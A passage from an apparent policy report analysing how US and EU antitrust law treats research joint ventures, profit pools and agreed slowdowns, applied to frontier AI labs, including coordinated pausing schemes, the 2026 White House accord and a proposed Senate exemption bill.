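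Partners can also limit the damages they may owe by telling the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of signing, who they are and what the venture is for. One of the agencies then publishes a notice. A successful antitrust plaintiff normally collects three times its losses, but against a venture that has notified the agencies, it collects only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, as long as the conduct falls within what the partners disclosed. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may have to pay the venture's legal costs.

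This makes ventures, including harmful ones, less risky for the firms. In the earlier example of two firms whose research doesn't leak, joint budgets raised the firms' profit by about $60 million and cost their customers about $116 million. If customers who won in court received damages based on their whole loss, the agreement would be unprofitable when the firms' chance of losing was above 17 percent with triple damages, or above 52 percent with actual damages.

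The Act also lists conduct that it does not protect, such as dividing up markets, restricting the sale of products that the venture didn't make, and exchanging information about prices, costs or sales that the venture doesn't need. Excluding these exchanges is a sensible precaution, given the evidence that some firms use ventures to collude.

For a research race, the most important exclusion from the Act's protection covers agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of confidential information or the venture's results. Partners may jointly set the venture's own spending. But to end a race, they must also stop racing in their own laboratories, and the Act generally doesn't protect a promise to do that. Such a promise isn't automatically illegal, but the partners lose the limit on damages and the guarantee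 that courts will apply the rule of reason.

In the best arrangement for the two-stage race, the firms did the early research together, developed their products separately and pooled 75 percent of the final prize. The Act would probably protect the joint research, which is the sort of project Congress had in mind, but not the pool. The pool would divide profits from products that each firm developed alone, and the Act protects licensing only of inventions that come out of the venture.

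### Agreements to hold research back

In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. According to the court in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the government charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on such equipment from others. The government had encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution control. But according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the Justice Department alleged that they had cooperated to impede it, starting as far back as 1953.

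After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order that the parties accept without a trial. According to the *Environmental Law Reporter* (1982), the decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. To remedy an agreement to do less research, the decree therefore banned some of the sharing that the government had once encouraged.

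The carmakers settled, so no trial established how much they had delayed cleaner cars. A private suit over the same conduct, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), didn't establish it either. The plaintiffs relied mainly on a 1955 agreement in which the carmakers licensed their pollution-control patents to one another, and they conceded that proof of any specific delay was not part of the case. Katz found that free cross-licences lower innovation, which suggests that the 1955 agreement could have slowed research even if the carmakers had not agreed on timing.

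Economic theory also gives a reason to distrust this agreement. A driver who buys a cleaner car pays for it, but everyone nearby benefits from the cleaner air. The profit from inventing a pollution control was therefore probably much smaller than the invention's value to the public, and agreements to slow research do the most harm when that gap is large.

### Can safety justify less competition?

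The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members in the 1970s. Its code of ethics barred members from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap and dangerous work on bridges and buildings.

The trial court rejected this defence without findings on whether competition really was dangerous, and the Supreme Court held in *Professional Engineers* that none were needed. Under the rule of reason, a court may consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, but not whether competition itself is bad for the public, because Congress has already decided that question. The Court called the society's safety argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

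The ruling leaves some room for safety arguments. The Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, and it allowed the society to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Firms can also argue that a common safety standard helps customers compare products, or makes a product good enough for people to buy. It is much harder for them to argue that the public is safer when they compete less, although that is true in many models of dangerous races.

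Specialists disagree about how strict this makes the rule of reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts on safety agreements between AI companies. One thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. Others thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate safety cooperation.

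The Supreme Court said that arguments for less competition in an industry belong in Congress, which can exempt the industry by statute. Congress had already done this for newspapers in 1970, a year after the Tucson decision, when it allowed many joint operating agreements that involved a failing paper. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill that would protect cooperation on AI security risks.

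### The missing guidelines

For more than two decades, firms planning a venture could consult guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in April 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would assess a collaboration and described "safety zones" in which they would normally not challenge it. One zone, for competition in research, covered a venture if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for its own. The zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

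The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. They considered the guidelines out of date on economic methods, business practice and case law, and told companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead, as Winston & Strawn explain in *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. The withdrawal did not change the law, including the 1984 Act, but firms lost the clearest official statement of which ventures the agencies would not challenge.

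On February 23, 2026, under new leadership, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance and invited comments until April 24. In the FTC's announcement, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses in the dark. The agencies were still working on the revision on July 1, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). On November 17, most of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance, and no new guidelines had appeared by early December.

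In the meantime, firms can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this route, though a letter would not stop customers from suing.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and it expressly mentions agreements that limit or control technical development. Some agreements break the rule by their *object*, which means they are so harmful by nature that authorities can condemn them without measuring their effects. Others break it only if they harm competition or are likely to. This distinction is similar to the American one between the per se rule and the rule of reason.

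Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 contains a written exception. Firms may keep a restrictive agreement if they can show that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, wider benefits such as cleaner air can count if customers in the affected market are among those who benefit. A safety argument therefore has a better chance under Article 101 than under *Professional Engineers*.

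Most joint research doesn't need to go through this test because it falls under a *block exemption*, Commission Regulation 2023/1066, which took effect in July 2023. If the partners sell competing products that the research might improve or replace, their combined market share can't exceed 25 percent when they sign the agreement. The exemption lasts as long as the research does, and continues for seven years after the first sale if the partners also exploit the results together. Every partner must have full access to the final results.

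The partners lose the exemption for the whole agreement if it fixes prices or limits output or sales, apart from certain arrangements for joint production and selling. They also lose it if the agreement stops them from doing research in unrelated fields, or in the same field after the project ends. They may promise not to do competing research in that field during the project, though the American Act usually does not protect such a promise.

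The market-share limit does not apply to partners that have no existing products that compete, which can include two firms racing to invent something entirely new. The Commission had proposed to exempt such firms only if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside their venture, but it dropped this condition from the final regulation. A genuine venture that ends a race for a new product can therefore qualify for the European exemption, although the Commission can withdraw the exemption if the venture substantially restricts competition in innovation.

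Agreements to hold technology back do not receive the same favourable treatment. In July 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over a cartel with Daimler, which was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014, the carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also let each other know that they would not compete to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

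This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, with no price-fixing or market-sharing, so the Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent. It treated the agreement as a restriction by object, but told the carmakers that other parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and joint development of dosing software.

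### Where the law and the racing models conflict

Under both legal systems, firms can share research much more easily than they can agree to do less of it. In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, the benefit comes from doing less research, because that saves the firms money.

That benefit is hard to present in court because it goes to the firms rather than their customers. Suppose, as before, that two firms race for a prize of $100 million and the discovery is worth $300 million to society. The best pool for society as a whole contains 42 percent of the prize. It raises the two firms' profit by about $15 million, but everyone else loses about $8 million because the discovery comes later. The Ninth Circuit calls the good of consumers the "touchstone" of the Sherman Act, and Article 101 requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. A court that applied either standard strictly would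 reject this pool and every other pool in the model, because customers gain from a faster discovery and pay nothing for the research.

Savings on research don't help customers through lower prices either. The winner sets its price after it has spent the research money, so it will charge whatever earns the most from then on. The firms would have a better case if they spent the savings on untried methods, as in Brunner and colleagues' example, because the discovery would then become more likely. They would also have a better case if the race endangered customers, but an American court might regard that as the argument the engineers lost.

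The law and the models also conflict over who should take part. Under both the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and the old safety zone, an agreement was less suspect if it left strong competitors outside. But in a race, outsiders speed up when the members slow down. Suppose five firms are competing for the $100 million and two agree to act as one, leaving the three outside efforts that the safety zone required. By the formula for the made-up race, each member's expected profit falls from $3.6 million to $2.8 million. An agreement among all five would be profitable, but it would also face the most suspicion.

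This makes the safety zone a better filter for regulators than it might seem. Two firms with three strong rivals gain nothing by slowing their research, at least in this example, so if they want a venture, they probably expect it to avoid duplicated work or produce something new.

The law can also be too generous to ventures, since customers may pay more if partners share results without a joint budget, or set a joint budget without sharing results. The European exemption addresses the second problem by requiring partners to give each other full access to the results. The American Act has no such condition, so partners who set a joint budget without sharing results still receive its protection.

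## Applying antitrust law to frontier AI labs

Frontier labs, the companies developing the most advanced AI, could make their race less intense by pooling future profits, doing safety research together, building a model together or agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI. Courts are most likely to accept joint safety research, but it would not reduce the reward for winning. Agreeing to limit speed would slow the race most directly but carry the most legal risk.

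### Pooling future profits

In Gan's model, three labs that pooled half of their $300 billion prize would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. If they pooled only that extra prize, they would still compete for today's customers. This would help them argue that their agreement was more like the supermarkets' in *California v. Safeway* than the Tucson newspapers'.

Frontier labs that share prizes or form research joint ventures would have to avoid agreeing on prices. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of labs that promise not to undercut each other so that they can all afford safety research. Courts could condemn that promise as price-fixing, even if the motive were good.

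A lab could avoid the legal problem by promising on its own to donate any extraordinary profits, since the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, one lab's pledge raises safety only when that lab is ahead. Suppose two labs each consider losing as bad as a disaster, and one pledges its whole prize to a cause that both value at 80 percent of the money. Its rival now has little to fear from losing, so if the pledging lab is ahead by 0.1, it can raise its safety level from 0.1 to 0.5 and keep its lead. If the rival is ahead by 0.1, the rival's safety level can't go above 0.1, because the pledging lab still gets nothing by losing and will cut corners to catch up.

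Both labs therefore need to pledge. Bova, Müller and Harack's clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so it looks much more like an agreement between competitors.

### A stake in a rival and a promise to help one

Some AI developers would already gain from a rival's success. Google and Amazon, which build models of their own, own stakes in Anthropic.

The made-up race for $100 million suggests how much a stake might slow a race. Suppose Firm A owns 10 percent of Firm B but has no say in running it, and B owns none of A. A would lower its success rate from 0.62 to 0.56, because it would receive some of B's winnings. B would stay at 0.62, so the total rate would fall only from 1.24 to 1.19. If each firm instead promised to pay the other $10 million if it won, the total would fall to 1.01.

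A stake in a rival can also attract a regulator's attention, because the owner has less reason to compete with it. The relevant rule is section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits anticompetitive mergers and acquisitions.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026) reports in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the promise was still in the charter in March 2026. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how close they must be, so OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

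If OpenAI decided on its own to stop competing, that would not be an agreement. But a rival would presumably have to accept OpenAI's assistance, and Felstead thinks a court might then find an anticompetitive agreement to limit output.

The charter clause also doesn't say that OpenAI will be paid if it stops competing. In the two-stage race, an intermediate patent that forced the follower to stop made both firms work faster at the start, because each had more to lose by falling behind. If every lab made OpenAI's promise, AI labs could speed up for the same reason, unless the lab that stopped received part of the prize.

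### Joint safety research

Felstead writes that labs could work together on safety by testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing methods and computing power, or developing common technical standards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, possibly because they feared antitrust scrutiny.

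Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably survive the rule of reason. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that labs have more room for it than the debate about an exemption suggests. The main danger is that labs will exchange commercial information while working together. A lab that lets a rival test an unreleased model may also reveal when it plans to sell the model, which could help the two avoid competing.

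The 1984 Act should protect much of this research, but it guarantees the rule of reason only to people who are making or carrying out a contract for a joint venture. Schnabel and Crane argue that formal contracts often don't suit AI security research because it moves so fast. A researcher who finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model might want to contact the rival immediately, but the law is too unclear for a company lawyer to simply approve the call.

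Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns have kept its members from discussing how to counter *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Schnabel and Crane treat fear of antitrust law as a central obstacle to cooperation, though they accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also matter.

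Joint safety research could make it less dangerous for labs to rush, but they would still have the same reason to rush. In Gan's model, labs that do more safety work also speed up, which undoes part of the benefit. Working together to prevent distillation might intensify the race, because winning is worth more if nobody can copy the result. It could also make the leading labs safer, since a longer lead over imitators would give them more time for precautions.

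### Building a frontier model together

Labs that developed their most advanced model together would have no reason to race each other to build it. In Gan's model, the race is less dangerous with two labs than with three. If all three worked together, no lab could gain a head start or leave part of the danger to a rival, so their racing hurdle would be the same as under the common rule.

Two labs that built a model together would still be racing if each continued to train its own competing models. The 1984 Act usually does not protect a promise to stop such outside work. The labs could end the race by merging their AI businesses completely, but antitrust authorities could challenge the merger under the Clayton Act.

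The small number of frontier labs makes a joint model harder to defend. Felstead doubts that the safety zones in the withdrawn guidelines would help these labs even if the agencies revived the guidelines, because the zones required several independent competitors or a small market share. The partners would also have to avoid dividing customers. If one took businesses and the other took consumers, a court would probably treat the arrangement as illegal per se.

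Felstead suggests a more modest arrangement in which labs jointly build models for safety tests and comparisons. Courts would probably accept this more easily, but it would leave the race for commercial models unchanged.

### Agreed limits on speed

A lab that pauses to deal with a danger may fall behind its competitors. In the earlier example of three labs competing for a $300 billion prize, a lab that paused alone for a month would lose about $5.5 billion, mostly because its chance of winning would fall. If all three paused, each would lose only about $0.5 billion.

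In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a way to make labs stop together. As Felstead describes the scheme, it has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers receive notice and also pause work on similar models and related publications.
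4. Researchers investigate the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once it meets certain safety thresholds.

This scheme restricts labs only when a test finds a danger, so it harms customers less than a general limit on the speed of development would. But it can't prevent dangers that the tests miss.

Alaga and Schuett consider four versions. Felstead's analysis implies that their legal exposure differs greatly:

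| Version | What makes labs pause | Exposure under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab has its own contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain |
| Pausing agreement | The labs promise each other to have their models tested, report failures and pause | High, with a risk of per se illegality |
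| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for doing what the law requires |

The pausing agreement is risky because courts ordinarily treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se. They sometimes make exceptions, for example when they have little experience with a type of agreement or when competitors must cooperate for a product to exist at all. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests might help labs argue for the rule of reason, but the labs would still be promising to stop work because of a rival's test result.

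Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause is more likely to work if labs commit to it, notify each other of failures, check compliance and penalise cheating, but that each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that the labs made an agreement and what its terms were.

Anthropic argues that a credible pause needs rules for when it starts, when it ends and who settles disputes. If three labs put those rules in a contract, the contract would provide much of the evidence for an antitrust case against them. Keeping the terms vague would leave less evidence, but it would also give the labs less reason to trust each other.

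Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have to distinguish their case from *Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to labs, because AI could cause catastrophic harm, largely to people who are not the labs' customers. A lab's lawyers might still advise against a pause if defending it could take years and losing could mean paying triple damages.

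Labs might be able to slow down without any agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace because each expects that if it speeds up, the other will too. Felstead notes that courts have not treated this kind of unspoken coordination as a violation of the Sherman Act. The labs would need to see how far their rivals had advanced, perhaps through public reports by outside evaluators. If they gave each other private updates instead, a plaintiff could use them as evidence of an agreement.

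### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. It did not expect a pause by one lab to achieve much, because another would take the lead.

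On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

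The petition did not ask any company to slow down immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios. Competitors can generally lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law, so a joint request for these tools is much safer than a private agreement to slow down.

In September, Amodei asked for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. The subscribers who sued four labs later that month will have to prove that the labs agreed to slow down together. Public statements in favour of a joint slowdown may help their case, but they do not by themselves prove an agreement.

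President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI made a much weaker commitment on September 29, when they signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as deliberately light-touch. It calls for strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding," according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

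These terms raise few antitrust problems by themselves, because each company can hire an auditor and supervise its own work without coordinating with rivals. But Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." If labs used the accord to compare unreleased models or agree on when to release them, the accord could become evidence against them. Trump's support would not necessarily protect them, since the government had also encouraged carmakers to cooperate on pollution control before it sued them in 1969.

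The accord set no speed limit and, judging by Gan's model, would not slow the race. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a speed limit. Labs would agree on changing limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web.

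Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so they might continue to race in a way the limit did not measure.

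A public proposal and a public reply don't amount to an agreement to slow down. But if the labs adopted a common limit, they would have something close to Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement. Better measurement would help them detect cheating, but it would also make the terms clearer to a court.

### Safety as a cover for collusion

Critics worry that a few large labs could use safety to protect their profits. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on September 15 that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulations and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). According to Law360, the Trump administration called the labs' request "moat-digging," an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request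 a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks instead.

The race models partly support this suspicion. Firms in an ordinary race can profit by slowing down together while their customers wait longer, so labs might want such an agreement even if the race posed no danger. Labs could also choose safety tests that they can afford but smaller competitors can't.

One antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, other groups would demand the same treatment for their own social goals.

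Supporters of coordination mostly answer that they want a narrow exception. Felstead opposes any general exemption for AI labs and wants conditions that stop labs from using a pause as cover for collusion. The labs can also argue that even a costly delay could be worthwhile if it greatly reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

Labs may profit from slowing down, so their willingness to do so can't show how large the danger is. Outside tests and the terms of the agreement would be better evidence. The safety justification for an agreement is more credible if the agreement covers only models that fail a test, ends when they pass, and doesn't restrict prices. It would be more credible still if someone other than the labs decided when the agreement applied.

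Many critics also want the government to play this role. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the accord and called on Congress to act, saying self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce experts preferred direct regulation of frontier models to an exemption.

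### What new guidance could do

The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the legal risk of joint safety research by explaining which exchanges of information they consider lawful. They did this for cybersecurity in April 2014, when they announced that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate information sharing. They could also say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, as Felstead recommends.

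Guidance is easier to change than a statute. One U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert considered this an advantage, because technological developments could make a statutory exemption obsolete. But labs might hesitate to rely on guidance that a new administration could withdraw.

Guidance also can't stop customers or state governments from suing. Enough uncertainty remained after the 2014 statement that Congress passed a cybersecurity exemption in December 2015, as Schnabel and Crane recount. A Justice Department business review letter can't stop those suits either, and it can take months, which is too slow if a lab has just found an urgent problem.

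### The proposed exemption

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, with supporters from both parties in the House. The bill would let companies share information and assistance to deal with certain AI security risks. Unlike the 2015 cybersecurity law, it would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, use or release of AI.

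The bill covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or hostile use by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption or loss of control of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
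- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

Other reasons for slowing down would not qualify. Labs could not use the exemption just to give workers more time to adjust to automation, for example.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed risk. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action served any other purpose. That could be hard to prove if a delay also saved the labs billions of dollars.

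Before starting a coordinated delay, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction, but they would not need approval. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose or if their agreement was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

Schnabel and Crane think these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. (They helped develop an earlier version of the proposal, and their organisation advised the bill's sponsors.) But the U.S. Senate bill sets no time limit on a delay and requires the Justice Department to keep the notice secret, so customers might not know there was an agreement to challenge. Its information-sharing exemption explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, but its provision for delays does not repeat this list. Companies that agreed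 to a delay would still have to satisfy the exclusive-purpose test.

Felstead suggested amending the 1984 Act to allow safety pauses under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Those conditions would make it easier to detect an agreement that continued after the danger had passed.

The Senate bill probably would not cover a profit pool, because a pool doesn't directly delay or limit anybody's work and the labs would have trouble proving that safety was its only purpose. A joint commercial model would face the same difficulty. A model that labs built together only to test for listed risks would be more likely to qualify.

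### A law that requires labs to slow down

Congress could instead require developers to stop when their models crossed specified danger thresholds. Felstead explains that this would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with each other. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026.

A binding law would also apply to American labs that refused to join a voluntary pause. Each lab could slow down without waiting for its rivals to agree, and the government could penalise cheating without the penalty becoming evidence of a conspiracy. Legislators could consider the customers who would wait longer and the people a catastrophe would harm, whereas a pact between labs would probably reflect the labs' own interests.

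A law requiring labs to pause after a failed test would not automatically permit them to make other agreements, such as agreements to pool their profits or divide their customers.

The three routes would therefore help with different agreements:

| Agreement | New agency guidance | U.S. Senate bill | Law requiring labs to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit pool | Could explain how agencies would assess it | Probably not covered | Not covered unless the law says so |
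| Joint safety research | Could reassure labs but not stop private or state suits | Covered for the listed risks | Covered only if the law requires or permits it |
| Joint frontier model | Could say how many outside competitors agencies expect | Probably not covered if the model is commercial | Not covered unless the law says so |
| Agreed speed limits | Could say when the rule of reason applies but not stop private or state suits | Covered for the listed risks, with advance notice | Limits come from the law, so labs need no agreement |

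### Labs in other countries

None of these routes would make foreign labs slow down. Schnabel and Crane report Meserole's testimony that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, but that distillation had helped reduce the lead to four to six months. If foreign labs kept working at the same speed, a six-month pause by American labs could use up the whole lead.

The loss might be smaller if foreign labs depend on copying American models, because a pause would leave them less to copy. Copying could help them catch up, but they would need to do more of their own research to overtake the American labs. In the made-up race, by contrast, the outsider does all its own research and speeds up when the other firms slow down.

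American labs could also try to protect their lead by giving only trusted partners early access to new models. Schnabel and Crane explain that this may require coordination, because if several labs have similar models, foreign labs need access to only one to copy its abilities. An agreement to restrict access could break current antitrust law, but the Senate bill might protect it.

Anthropic's proposed pause would include leading labs in several countries. An American exemption could make it easier for American labs to take part, but it would not protect them from European competition law or get Chinese labs to join. Signers of the July petition asked for an international effort partly for this reason. Trump showed little interest in slowing down with China when the accord was signed. According to Rugaber and colleagues, he told reporters that the United States was leading and that the race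 would have no "second place."
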